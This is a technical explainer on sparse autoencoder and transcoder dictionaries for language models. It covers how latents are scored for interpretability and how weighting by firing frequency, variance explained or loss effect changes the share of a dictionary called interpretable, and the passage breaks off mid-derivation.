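# How much of a language model do interpretable dictionary latents account for? Weighting by firing frequency, variance explained and causal effect

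## Sparse dictionaries and how a latent is scored as interpretable

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on a language model's internal activity to split that activity into parts a person can describe. Researchers call these parts latents and the full set a dictionary, which may hold thousands or millions of them. Someone who finds a clear meaning in most of a sample of latents has learned something about the dictionary, but not how much of the language model's work those latents account for, because latents differ enormously in how often they are active and how much they contribute when they are. Measuring that share requires knowing what a latent is and how people judge whether one is interpretable.

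### Neurons, latents and decoder directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for every token, called the activation at that layer. Each layer includes a block called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), and inside this block each coordinate of the vector is the output of one neuron. The MLP adds its result to the residual stream, a running total that later layers take as input.

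Interpreting a language model one neuron at a time mostly fails, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. This is called polysemanticity. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports a neuron in a small one-layer model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) describes one suspected cause, superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space, meaning its own combination of neurons. These directions overlap, but the overlap does little harm as long as only a few features are present at once.

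Superposition is probably not the only reason single neurons respond to mixtures of contexts. Bricken and colleagues also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and single neurons still responded to mixtures. Their toy calculation shows why. Suppose a model has one on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires in only one context, the model can predict that context's token with certainty but must split its probability equally among three tokens in the others, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires in two contexts, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training favours the mixed neuron because its loss is lower.

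An SAE looks for the directions instead of the neurons. In the standard form, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give, an encoder turns the activation $x$ into a longer vector $f(x)$, and a decoder turns that back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

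ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry $f_i(x)$ is the activation of latent $i$ on that token, and the latent fires when its activation is above zero. Its decoder direction $d_i$ is a column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ and is the same for every text. The latent's contribution to the reconstruction is this direction scaled by its activation. Bricken and colleagues fitted dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents to a layer of 512 neurons. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4.

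With so many latents available, good reconstruction would be easy if all of them could fire at once. Training therefore minimises a sum of two terms:

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error and the second penalises latent activity. Raising $\lambda$ gives fewer active latents per token but a worse reconstruction. The penalty also shrinks every activation towards zero. Gao and colleagues avoid this shrinkage by replacing the penalty with the TopK rule, which keeps the $k$ largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero.

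A good trade-off between the two terms does not make the latents interpretable, so interpretability has to be measured separately. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE that fires a single latent per token could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly. It would have one latent for each possible activation, and nobody would learn anything from it.

A transcoder uses the same two equations as an SAE but has a different target. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders to predict an MLP block's output from its input, so the first term of the loss becomes $\|\mathrm{MLP}(x)-\mathrm{TC}(x)\|_2^2$, where $\mathrm{TC}(x)$ is the transcoder's output. While an SAE describes the activations at one point in the network, a transcoder can replace the MLP block, and its latents are then steps in the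 substitute computation.

### Firing frequency and L0

The firing frequency of a latent is the share of tokens on which it fires. L0 is the average number of latents that fire on a token. The two are closely tied. Over $N$ tokens, write $\mathbf{1}[f_i(x_t)>0]$ for a quantity that is 1 when latent $i$ fires on token $t$ and 0 otherwise. Then

$$L_0 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\sum_{i}\mathbf{1}[f_i(x_t)>0] = \sum_{i}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\mathbf{1}[f_i(x_t)>0] = \sum_i p_i$$

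where $p_i$ is the firing frequency of latent $i$. Counting the firings token by token or latent by latent gives the same total, so L0 is the sum of all the firing frequencies. A TopK dictionary with 32,768 latents and $k = 32$ has an average frequency of 32/32,768, or about one token in a thousand. Individual latents can sit very far from that average. One latent that fires on half of all tokens adds as much to L0 as 5,000 latents that each fire on one token in ten thousand.

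Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, call a latent dense when it fires on more than 10% of tokens. A latent is dead when it does not fire over a long stretch of text, which Gao and colleagues set at 10 million tokens. In their runs, up to 90% of latents died when no steps were taken to prevent it. With preventive steps, only 7% died in the 16-million-latent dictionary.

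How often a latent fires also depends on the text. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Google's Gemma 2 9B over 10 million tokens of web text, in passages of 256 tokens. They found that 15% of the latents never fired. On a corpus closer to the dictionary's training text, the figure was 1%, so a latent that seems dead on one corpus may fire on another.

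### Writing an explanation and testing it

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the procedure that most later work adapts. It used GPT-4 to both write and score explanations of neurons. Paulo and colleagues adapted the procedure to latents as follows.

1. Run the language model and its dictionary over a large body of text, and record where each latent fires and how strongly.
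2. For one latent, pick 40 snippets of 32 tokens on which it fires. Give them to a language model, the explainer, with the firing tokens marked and their strengths listed, and ask for a short explanation.
3. Take fresh snippets, some on which the latent fires and some on which it is silent. Give a second model, the judge, the explanation and the snippets without the true activations, and ask it to predict where the latent fires.
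4. Compare the predictions with the record. The agreement is the latent's interpretability score.

The choice of snippets in the second step affects the explanation. Paulo and colleagues found that an explainer shown only the strongest firings writes a precise explanation that misses many of the weaker ones. Snippets from the whole range of strengths give wider coverage, but sometimes lead to an explanation too vague to be useful. Other methods start from what a latent does to the model's output, and *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a language model to produce an explanation directly from the decoder direction. The third and fourth steps can test an explanation from any source, provided it makes a prediction about text.

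What the judge must predict varies. In simulation, Bills and colleagues' original method, it gives a number for every token, and the score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted activations $s_t$ and the true ones $a_t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar{a})(s_t-\bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t-\bar{s})^2}}$$

Bricken and colleagues instead used the Spearman correlation, which compares ranks, over 540 tokens per latent. Doubling every prediction or adding the same constant to each doesn't change the Pearson correlation, so the score can be perfect even if the predicted activations have the wrong size. This matters when simulated activations replace the real ones in the model.

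Detection requires less of the judge, which reads a whole snippet and answers only whether the latent fires anywhere in it. In fuzzing, some tokens in the snippet are marked, and the judge answers whether they are the ones on which the latent fires. An explanation that names the right word but the wrong context can do well at fuzzing and worse at detection. Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 latents with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge costs about $590 by detection, $680 by fuzzing and $3,600 by the cheaper form of simulation. They also had people rate 81 explanations, and the rank correlation with those ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Karvonen and colleagues adopted a detection-style test for their benchmark of more than 200 SAEs.

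### One latent through detection scoring

Gao and colleagues cite an example from Bills and colleagues in which an explanation scored highly despite being too broad. The unit fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but the explanation covered every use of "stop". The following invented numbers show how this happens.

Suppose the explainer writes "the word 'stop'". The test has ten snippets on which the latent fires and ten random ones on which it is silent. The judge answers yes to nine of the first ten; the tenth contains "won't quit", on which the latent fires weakly. None of the random snippets contains "stop", so the judge answers no to all ten. Sensitivity, the share of truly active snippets that the judge labels active, is 9/10. Specificity, the share of truly inactive ones that it labels inactive, is 10/10. The usual score is balanced accuracy, the mean of the two:

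$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.9 + 1.0) = 0.95$$

Guessing gives 0.5, so this looks excellent. But if eight of the random snippets are replaced with ones such as "the bus stop" and "stop at the sign", where the latent does not fire, the judge follows the explanation and answers yes to all eight. Specificity falls to 2/10 and the score to 0.55. Correcting the explanation to "'stop' after a negation" returns specificity to 10/10 and the score to 0.95, even though the latent is the same throughout.

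So the score depends on the explanation and the test snippets as well as the latent. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) survey 138 SAE studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. They treat a description as a hypothesis and grade the evidence for it. A label that rests on selected firing examples is weak evidence, prediction on unseen snippets is moderate, and tests with hard negatives like the bus stop are stronger. Many published explanations would probably score worse on the stronger tests. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked whether neurons fired on all and only the inputs that GPT-4's explanations picked out. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates, though a short explanation is less likely to be right for a neuron than for a latent.

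The test items can also reveal the answer. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored fuzzing runs for 500 latents of GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing dictionaries. The site had cut most of the firing snippets so that the token with the strongest activation was exactly in the middle. A rule that ignored the explanation and answered yes whenever the middle token was marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, against 0.838 for the language-model judges. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the site's code, and under a more cautious assumption about their positions the rule's accuracy falls to 0.880. There is little sign that the judges used this shortcut. In a separate test on 49 latents, simulation scores from snippets with this flaw ranked the latents much as scores from ordinary text did (a rank correlation of 0.73), but the scores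 from the flawed snippets were higher. Comparisons between latents therefore look safer than absolute scores, which is a problem for any figure such as "80% of latents are interpretable", because it usually depends on a cutoff in the absolute score.

### Human ratings and intruder tests

People can score latents themselves. In Bricken and colleagues' study, one member of the team rated latents and neurons on a scale up to 14, without knowing which was which. The score reflected how confident the rater was in an interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the tokens that made the unit fire and the tokens the unit made more likely. The rater scored separate bands of activation strength, so that a unit's rating did not depend only on its strongest examples. The median score was 0 for neurons and 12 for bands of latent activity.

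As a control, Bricken and colleagues also fitted a dictionary to a transformer whose weights they had randomly shuffled, so it had learned nothing. The human rater preferred the trained model's latents, but the automated score had a higher median for the shuffled model's, many of which fired on a single token and were trivial to explain. A high automated score is therefore evidence that a latent is easy to describe, but not that the model computes anything interesting with it.

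All the automated methods so far score the latent and its explanation together, so a clear latent with a clumsy explanation gets a low score. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) removes the explanation. In its intruder test, a person or a language model sees five snippets and has to pick the one on which the latent does not fire. The latent fires at similar strength on the other four. Guessing succeeds 20% of the time. On 56 latents from a small model, people succeeded 65% of the time on average, and 78% on the strongest firings. About one latent in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores and tended to be lower, so the language model was at least not finding patterns that people could not.

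An intruder test changes what "interpretable" means, because people only have to recognise the latent's pattern, without putting it into a sentence as an explanation-based score requires. Lindsey, Cunningham and Conerly (2024), in *Circuits Updates*, built similar tests at Anthropic in which the judge works from example snippets. They acknowledged that interpretability "remains a nebulous concept" and that each test captures one notion of it.

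Whichever notion of interpretability is used, it scores one latent at a time. Dunefsky and colleagues blindly rated 50 random latents from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, and judged 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the SAE latents interpretable. Reporting these results as 82% and 76% counts every latent equally. Nothing in the scoring procedure favours this rule over weighting each latent by its firing frequency or its share of the reconstruction, so a claim about the whole dictionary has to state which rule it uses.

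## Counting every latent equally, and what changes when latents are weighted

Weighting latents unequally can give a very different percentage for the same dictionary and the same scores, but only if the weights are correlated with the scores.

### The weighted score and the covariance identity

Suppose a dictionary has $n$ latents. Latent $i$ has an interpretability score $s_i$ and a weight $w_i$, which is zero or positive and measures how much the latent matters. The weighted score is

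$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The scores can be yes-or-no judgements, written as 1 and 0, or continuous numbers such as balanced accuracy. When every weight is 1, the formula gives the plain mean $\bar{s}$, which for yes-or-no judgements is the unweighted fraction. When $w_i$ is the firing frequency $p_i$, it gives the share of all firings that come from interpretable latents.

To find the gap between the weighted score and the plain mean, divide the top and bottom of the fraction by $n$ and subtract $\bar{s}$:

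$$S-\bar{s} \;=\; \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i s_i-\bar{w}\,\bar{s}}{\bar{w}} \;=\; \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,s)}{\bar{w}}$$

The numerator is the covariance of weight and score. It is positive when heavily weighted latents tend to score above average and negative when they tend to score below. If weight and score are uncorrelated, weighting doesn't change the average score, however unequal the weights are.

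A weak correlation can still matter a great deal. With $\rho$ for the correlation and $\sigma$ for a standard deviation, the same gap is

$$S-\bar{s} \;=\; \rho\,\sigma_s\,\frac{\sigma_w}{\bar{w}}$$

The last factor measures how much the weights vary relative to their mean. It can be very large for firing frequencies, because a few latents may fire hundreds of times as often as the rest.

Firing frequency also enters most other measures of importance. Let $m_i(t)$ be the size of what latent $i$ contributes on token $t$. This could be the squared length of the vector it adds to the reconstruction, or the rise in the model's loss when someone ablates the latent on that token. A silent latent contributes nothing, so $m_i(t)$ is zero wherever the latent does not fire. If it fires on $N_i$ of $N$ tokens, then

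$$w_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_t m_i(t)=\frac{N_i}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{t:\,f_i(x_t)>0} m_i(t)=p_i\,\bar{m}_i$$

A latent's importance averaged over all tokens is therefore its firing frequency times its average size per firing, $\bar{m}_i$. Weighting by frequency alone treats every firing as the same size.

### A dictionary of 1,000 latents

The following invented dictionary has 990 sparse latents, 940 of them interpretable, and 10 dense latents, none of them interpretable. "Energy" here means the squared length of a latent's contribution, which is 25 per firing for sparse latents and 4 for dense ones. Ablating a sparse latent on one token where it fires raises the loss by 0.05 nats (the unit of loss under natural logarithms), while ablating a dense one raises it by 0.002 nats.

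| Group | Latents | Firing frequency | Firings per token | Energy per token | Loss effect per token (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, interpretable | 940 | 0.2% | 1.88 | 47.0 | 0.094 |
| Sparse, uninterpretable | 50 | 0.2% | 0.10 | 2.5 | 0.005 |
| Dense, uninterpretable | 10 | 40% | 4.00 | 16.0 | 0.008 |
| **Interpretable share** | **94%** | | **31%** | **72%** | **88%** |

So the same dictionary is 94% interpretable by count and 31% by firings. The covariance identity gives the same gap. Dividing the covariance of frequency and score (−0.00374) by the mean frequency (0.00598) gives −0.63, which is 0.31 minus 0.94. The correlation between frequency and score is only about −0.40, but the gap is large because the standard deviation of the frequencies is 6.6 times their mean.

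The energy and loss figures depend on one further number, the size of a sparse firing relative to a dense one. Call this ratio $r$. The interpretable share is then

$$\frac{1.88\,r}{1.98\,r+4}$$

Let $r$ be how much a sparse firing counts relative to a dense one. At $r=1$, the share is the 31% obtained by counting firings. The energy figures have $r=25/4$, and the loss figures have $r=0.05/0.002=25$. The share passes one half at about $r=2.25$ and returns to 94% only at $r=200$. Each dense latent fires 200 times as often as each sparse one, so at that ratio every latent has the same total weight.

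The results would change under different assumptions. If the dense latents fired on 4% of tokens instead of 40%, the interpretable share by firings would be 79%. If their contributions had a squared length of 100 per firing, the share by energy would fall to 10%, well below the share by firings. If ablating a dense latent cost 0.1 nats per firing, the share by loss effect would be 19%. If the ten dense latents were interpretable, the order of the four measures would reverse, with shares of 95.0% by count, 95.3% by loss effect, 96.2% by energy and 98.3% by firings. How much weighting matters for a real dictionary therefore depends mostly on how often a handful of latents fire, what each firing does, and whether anyone can interpret them.

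The example also simplifies by adding up the latents' energies and loss effects as if they were independent. Decoder directions can overlap, and ablating two latents together can change the loss by more or less than the sum of the changes from ablating each alone. The 72% and 88% may therefore differ from the share of the reconstruction, or of the model's performance, that the interpretable latents provide together.

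### Equal counting in published studies

Bricken and colleagues excluded 11% of the 4,096 latents in their main dictionary before rating any for interpretability. Of the excluded latents, 168 fired on none of 100 million tokens, and 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million and had other unusual properties. They noted informally that almost none of the very rare latents they had looked at were interpretable. If 90% of the remaining 3,636 latents were interpretable and none of the excluded ones were, the unweighted fraction for the whole dictionary would be about 80%. The exclusion hardly affects a score weighted by firing frequency, because the 292 rare latents together produce fewer than 0.0003 firings per token.

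Whether dead latents are counted matters more in larger dictionaries. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model from Anthropic. About 2% of latents were dead in the dictionary with 1 million latents, 35% in the one with 4 million and 65% in the one with 34 million. In the largest, the interpretable share of live latents would be almost three times the interpretable share of all latents. The two shares are equal under any weighting that gives dead latents zero weight. For their automated comparison, Templeton and colleagues drew 100 latents and 100 neurons at random and found the latents significantly more interpretable on average.

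The score of a single latent also depends on how its activations are weighted. For the human ratings, Bricken and colleagues divided each unit's range of activation strengths into 11 evenly spaced bands, and their rater scored 412 bands from 162 latents and neurons. The median score for latents was 12 out of 14, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. This median counts every band equally, whether it contains a few strong firings or thousands of weak ones. The stronger bands fitted their interpretations better, so if most firings are weak, a median over firings would be lower.

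Bricken and colleagues used a similar mixture for their automated scores. Of the 60 short passages on which Claude had to predict a latent's activations, 30 came from across the range of firing strengths, 10 were random text, and 20 showed the latent's strongest tokens in other contexts. They also tried reweighting the passages to match their frequency in ordinary text. Most of their latents fire on between one token in a thousand and one in a million, so nearly all the weight went to random passages where the latent was silent, and an explanation with a small rate of false alarms scored badly. Many latents' scores dropped close to zero, while the scores of neurons, which are active much more often, changed less. Weighting whole latents by frequency avoids this problem because the weights are applied after each latent is scored, so they don't give silent tokens more influence on its score.

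In a second test, Claude read each explanation and judged whether a given token was one that the latent makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. The latent score is also an unweighted average, but this test at least concerns a latent's effect on the output.

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, ran larger studies at Google DeepMind on Gemma 2 9B. They compared TopK, Gated and JumpReLU dictionaries. In a JumpReLU dictionary, each latent has its own learned threshold and stays at zero below it. Five raters each judged one latent from each of 81 dictionaries, answering "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether it mostly responded to a single concept. The 405 ratings were similar for all three designs. In an automated study, Google's Gemini Flash model wrote explanations and simulated activations for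 1,000 latents in each of 154 dictionaries. Average scores were again about the same for the three designs, but varied widely within each. A dictionary with random, untrained weights scored much lower, though the mean correlation between its simulated and actual activations was still above zero. The scores may be somewhat too high because Gemini Flash simulated activations on the same passages it had used to write the explanations, although it did not see the activations the second time. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, reproduced both sets of results when they released more than 400 JumpReLU dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models.

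Samples like these contain almost no dense latents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that fewer than 0.06% of latents in their residual-stream dictionaries fired on more than 10% of tokens. If that limit also holds for the dictionaries they trained on other parts of the model, 405 uniform draws would include at most about 0.24 such latents on average, so the human study probably rated none. But 0.06% of a 131,000-latent dictionary is 79 latents, which together would add at least 8 to L0. The studies fairly compare typical latents across designs, but they can't show whether the latents that fire most often are interpretable.

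Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), in a progress update from the same Google DeepMind team, acknowledged that the earlier work had sampled latents uniformly after removing those with too little data. They now recommend also plotting frequency-weighted scores. To show why, they describe a deliberately bad dictionary for activations with $N$ coordinates. Nearly all its latents detect specific two-token sequences, and the remaining $N$ uninterpretable latents reconstruct the rest of the activation. With enough two-token latents, the unweighted average score is close to perfect, even though the uninterpretable latents do most of the reconstruction.

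Uniform sampling is still common. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports the unweighted mean of GPT-4o's scores for 100 latents drawn at random from each method's pool. Each pool contains only latents that passed filters on activation strength and number of contexts, so the mean describes only those latents. The automated test by Karvonen and colleagues scores each latent by accuracy on 14 sequences: 10 random ones, 2 where the latent fires most strongly, and 2 chosen with probability proportional to activation. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) uses this test with 21-token windows and reports the unweighted mean over a random 100 of the 1,000 latents scored in each dictionary.

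The mix of active and inactive sequences in such a test can make scores depend on firing frequency. A rare latent will usually be silent in all ten random sequences, so a judge who always answers "no" is right on 10 of 14, or 71%. If a latent instead fires independently on 40% of tokens, the chance that a 21-token sequence contains no firing is $0.6^{21}$, or about one in 45,000, so a judge who always answers "yes" is almost always right. Real firings cluster, so the effect will be weaker, but it could still raise the scores of dense latents regardless of their meaning. Balanced accuracy removes this advantage if the test includes enough active and inactive sequences.

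The average also depends on which firing frequencies are sampled. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a model that predicts protein structures, an early comparison matched latents by firing frequency. This happened to place the sample in a high-frequency band where almost no latent had a clear interpretation. The main study then sampled from the 20th to the 60th percentile of frequency, and 61 of its 141 latents scored above chance on an intruder test. Proteins are not text, so this is weak evidence about language models, but it shows that the same procedure can give very different averages at different frequencies.

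Scoring every latent removes sampling error, but the share that counts as interpretable still depends on the cutoff. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports detection scores for every latent in dictionaries of 32,768 latents, with each latent tested on 100 active and 100 inactive passages. The mean score was 0.72 and the quartiles were 0.62 and 0.8, so about 75% of the latents count as interpretable with a cutoff at 0.62 and about 25% with a cutoff at 0.8. Averaging the scores avoids the cutoff, but the resulting number is harder to put into words.

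### Splitting one latent into several

An unweighted fraction also depends on how finely the dictionary divides a concept. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64, a way of encoding data as text characters, in a dictionary of 512 latents and three in a dictionary of 4,096. Of the three, one responded more to letters, another more to digits, and the third to base64 strings that encode ordinary text. Together they seemed to cover the same tokens as the original latent. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts.

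Suppose a latent with firing frequency $p$ splits into $k$ latents that never fire on the same token and together cover every token where the original fired. Their frequencies add to $p$, so the total number of firings is unchanged, but the number of latents rises by $k-1$. In the 1,000-latent example, splitting each of the 940 interpretable latents into ten raises their share of the latent count from 94% to 99.4%, while their share of firings stays at 31%.

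Splitting the dense latents has the opposite effect. If each of the ten becomes 200 uninterpretable latents that each fire on 0.2% of tokens, the dictionary has 2,990 latents, 940 of them interpretable, and the interpretable share by count falls to 31%. All latents now fire equally often, so the share by firings is also 31%.

In real dictionaries, splits are messier. Bricken and colleagues found that latents can merge as well as split when the dictionary grows. If the new latents overlap, the total number of firings goes up. A narrower latent may also be easier to explain than the broad one it came from, in which case the weighted score should change. But Gemma Scope shows the general effect of width. Lieberum and colleagues compared dictionaries of 16,000 to 524,000 latents at one layer, all with an L0 (the average number of latents firing per token) of around 50. As width grew, most of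 the latents moved to lower frequencies, while a small group of very frequent ones remained. The average firing frequency fell about 32-fold between the narrowest dictionary and the widest. An unweighted fraction for a very wide dictionary therefore mostly describes latents that almost never fire.

### Dictionaries for randomly initialised transformers

Counting latents has another weakness, which weighting by frequency does not fix. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on models that had learned little or nothing, using the open Pythia language models in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They took some models as they were before training. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either throughout the model or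 everywhere except the vectors that represent input and output tokens. They then scored 100 random latents per dictionary by fuzzing, with Llama 3.1 70B as both explainer and judge.

In many settings, latents from the random models scored about as well as latents from the trained one. The gap was wider in the smallest models and narrow at 6.9 billion parameters. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's vector in a trained model with fresh random noise, so the same word had a different vector each time it appeared. Scores were then close to chance. This suggests that latents need some consistent pattern in the model to score well, but the pattern doesn't have to come from training.

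A likely explanation is that text contains many easily described patterns, and a random network preserves many of them. If every occurrence of "file" enters the network as the same vector, a dictionary can learn a latent for "file" whatever the network does next. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, which is consistent with later latents responding to more abstract things. In random models it was usually lower and did not grow in the same way. Their toy experiments suggested that random networks may also make their inputs sparser, but did not establish whether this matters more than preserving patterns already in the text.

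This agrees indirectly with the random-weights control in the one-layer model. Heap and colleagues cite that study as a case where automated scores distinguished trained from random models, but the random model had the higher median score over all latents because many of its latents responded to a single token. Among latents that responded to more than one token, Bricken and colleagues found that the trained model's scored higher and the random model's scored about as badly as neurons.

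*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a trained language model but fixed the dictionary's directions or its pattern of activations to random values. These dictionaries scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They did nearly as well when a simple classifier had to pick out concepts from a few latents (0.69 against 0.72) and slightly better at causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). A high average score is therefore poor evidence that a trained dictionary's latents are the model's own units.

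Weighting by frequency would not obviously help with either result, since latents for common words in a random transformer fire just as often as the words appear. Weighting by variance explained probably wouldn't either, because Heap and colleagues found that reconstruction quality was also broadly similar for trained and random models. A weight based on prediction loss is different, because a random transformer predicts text very badly with or without its latents, so ablating them removes no learned ability. Heap and colleagues similarly consider loss recovered meaningful only for the trained model. They conclude that a high average score is not enough to show that dictionaries find learned features in trained models, but not that dictionaries fail to find them.

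### When equal counting is the right choice

An unweighted fraction gives the probability that someone can interpret a latent picked at random. This is useful to a person browsing a dictionary or deciding whether to pay for explanations of all its latents. It is also useful for comparing latents with neurons, or one training method with another, provided the dictionaries have similar widths and the researchers treat dead latents the same way.

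Equal counting also gives rare latents as much influence on the score as common ones. Templeton and colleagues found latents for security flaws in code and for deception, which could matter a great deal on the few tokens where they fire. Under frequency weighting, a latent that fires on one token in a million has almost no effect on the score. The weighted score would therefore be a bad guide for someone searching for unexpected or dangerous concepts, who has good reason to care whether rare latents are readable.

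A uniform sample of latents estimates an unweighted fraction efficiently. If 94% of latents are interpretable, a sample of 100 estimates that figure with a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. In the 1,000-latent example, the same sample is nearly useless for estimating the share of firings that come from interpretable latents. It has a 35% chance of containing no dense latents, which would give an estimate of around 95%. One dense latent lowers the estimate to about 31%, and two lower it to about 19%. A better method is to draw firings at random from a large body of text and score the latent behind each one. Latents then enter the sample in proportion to how often they fire, so the plain mean of their scores estimates the frequency-weighted score.

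## Weighting latents by how often they fire

A person who uses a dictionary usually starts from a text. They run a passage through the model, see which latents fire and try to work out what each one means. Frequent latents turn up in almost every passage and most rare ones never do, so the unweighted fraction is a poor forecast of what this person will find. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore proposed averaging interpretability scores in proportion to firing frequency:

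$$S_{\mathrm{freq}}=\frac{\sum_i p_i s_i}{\sum_i p_i}=\frac{1}{L_0}\sum_i p_i s_i$$

The frequency-weighted score is the expected score of the latent behind a randomly drawn firing. This is roughly how interpretable a typical active latent is on a typical token, but it can differ from the average of per-token scores when some tokens have more active latents than others. Suppose 10 latents fire on one token, 9 of them interpretable, and 90 fire on another, 45 of them interpretable. Interpretable latents produce 54% of the firings, but the average of the two tokens' shares is 70%. The two averages agree for a TopK dictionary, which has the same number of active latents on every token. In other designs, the frequency-weighted score gives more weight to tokens on which many latents fire.

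The team's deliberately bad dictionary, in which two-token (bigram) latents vastly outnumber uninterpretable ones, shows how much the weighted and unweighted averages can differ. The residual stream of Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 coordinates, so a dictionary of this kind with 131,072 latents would need 3,584 uninterpretable ones, and the other 97% could be bigram latents. At most one bigram latent can fire on a token, because each token has only one predecessor. If half of the uninterpretable latents also fire, bigram latents account for at most one in 1,793 firings, or 0.06%.

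An L0 of about 1,800 would make the problem with that dictionary obvious, but a milder version is harder to notice. Suppose L0 is 100, and 200 uninterpretable latents each fire on a quarter of tokens. They make up 0.15% of the dictionary but account for half of its firings. The unweighted fraction of interpretable latents could then be as high as 99.8%, while the frequency-weighted fraction could not exceed 50%.

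Weighting by frequency can also give a dictionary a higher score than counting every feature equally. Korznikov and colleagues built synthetic activations out of known features and trained dictionaries on them. The dictionaries explained 71% of the variance but recovered only the most frequent 9% of the features. If there were 1,000 features and each one's frequency were proportional to 1 divided by its rank, the top 9% would account for 68% of all occurrences, so a dictionary that recovered only those features would score 68% when weighted by frequency.

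### Scores for four kinds of dictionary

Smith and colleagues tried the measure on dictionaries of 131,000 latents. They trained these from scratch on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT, Google's instruction-tuned version of the model, using instruction-tuning data. They compared four designs at a range of L0 values: TopK, Gated (which decides separately whether a latent fires and how strongly), standard JumpReLU, and a JumpReLU variant with an extra penalty on latents that fire often.

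For each latent, the explainer saw the sequences on which it fired most strongly, others from each band of activation strength, and random ones on which it didn't fire. The judge then read unlabelled sequences, including some on which the latent didn't fire, and estimated each sequence's highest token activation on a coarse scale. The score was the Spearman correlation between these estimates and the true values. This task requires less of the judge than predicting every token's activation, but more than detection, because the judge has to rank the sequences by strength.

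The unweighted averages showed no clear pattern. Gated and TopK dictionaries did slightly better at some levels of sparsity and the JumpReLU designs slightly worse. The frequency-weighted averages showed a much clearer pattern, falling as L0 rose for nearly all the dictionaries. The exception was the variant with the extra penalty, whose weighted score began to rise again at high L0. The team had no good explanation for this. At low L0, the Gated dictionaries seemed to score best.

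To find the source of the difference, the team plotted the average score by quantile of firing frequency for the standard JumpReLU dictionaries and one version of the variant. Frequent latents scored worse at every level of sparsity, although the variant still had some latents that were both frequent and interpretable. By the covariance identity, such a decline makes the weighted score lower than the plain mean.

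The team thinks the weighted score falls as L0 rises because sparsity pushes each latent towards a single meaning, so latents are less interpretable in dictionaries where more of them are active per token. A change in the mix of latents could also produce the fall. In the team's earlier runs on Gemma 2 9B, latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens almost disappeared from the sparsest dictionaries. As L0 rises, such latents may supply a growing share of all firings, which would lower the weighted score even if the other latents stayed equally interpretable. Comparing latents of the same frequency across dictionaries with different L0 would help separate the two explanations.

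### A penalty on frequent latents

The variant changes how training charges for firings. Standard JumpReLU training minimises the reconstruction error plus a constant $\lambda$ times the number of latents that fire on each token. Averaged over a batch of tokens, this penalty is

$$\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{M}\hat{\omega}_i=\lambda M\,\langle\hat{\omega}\rangle$$

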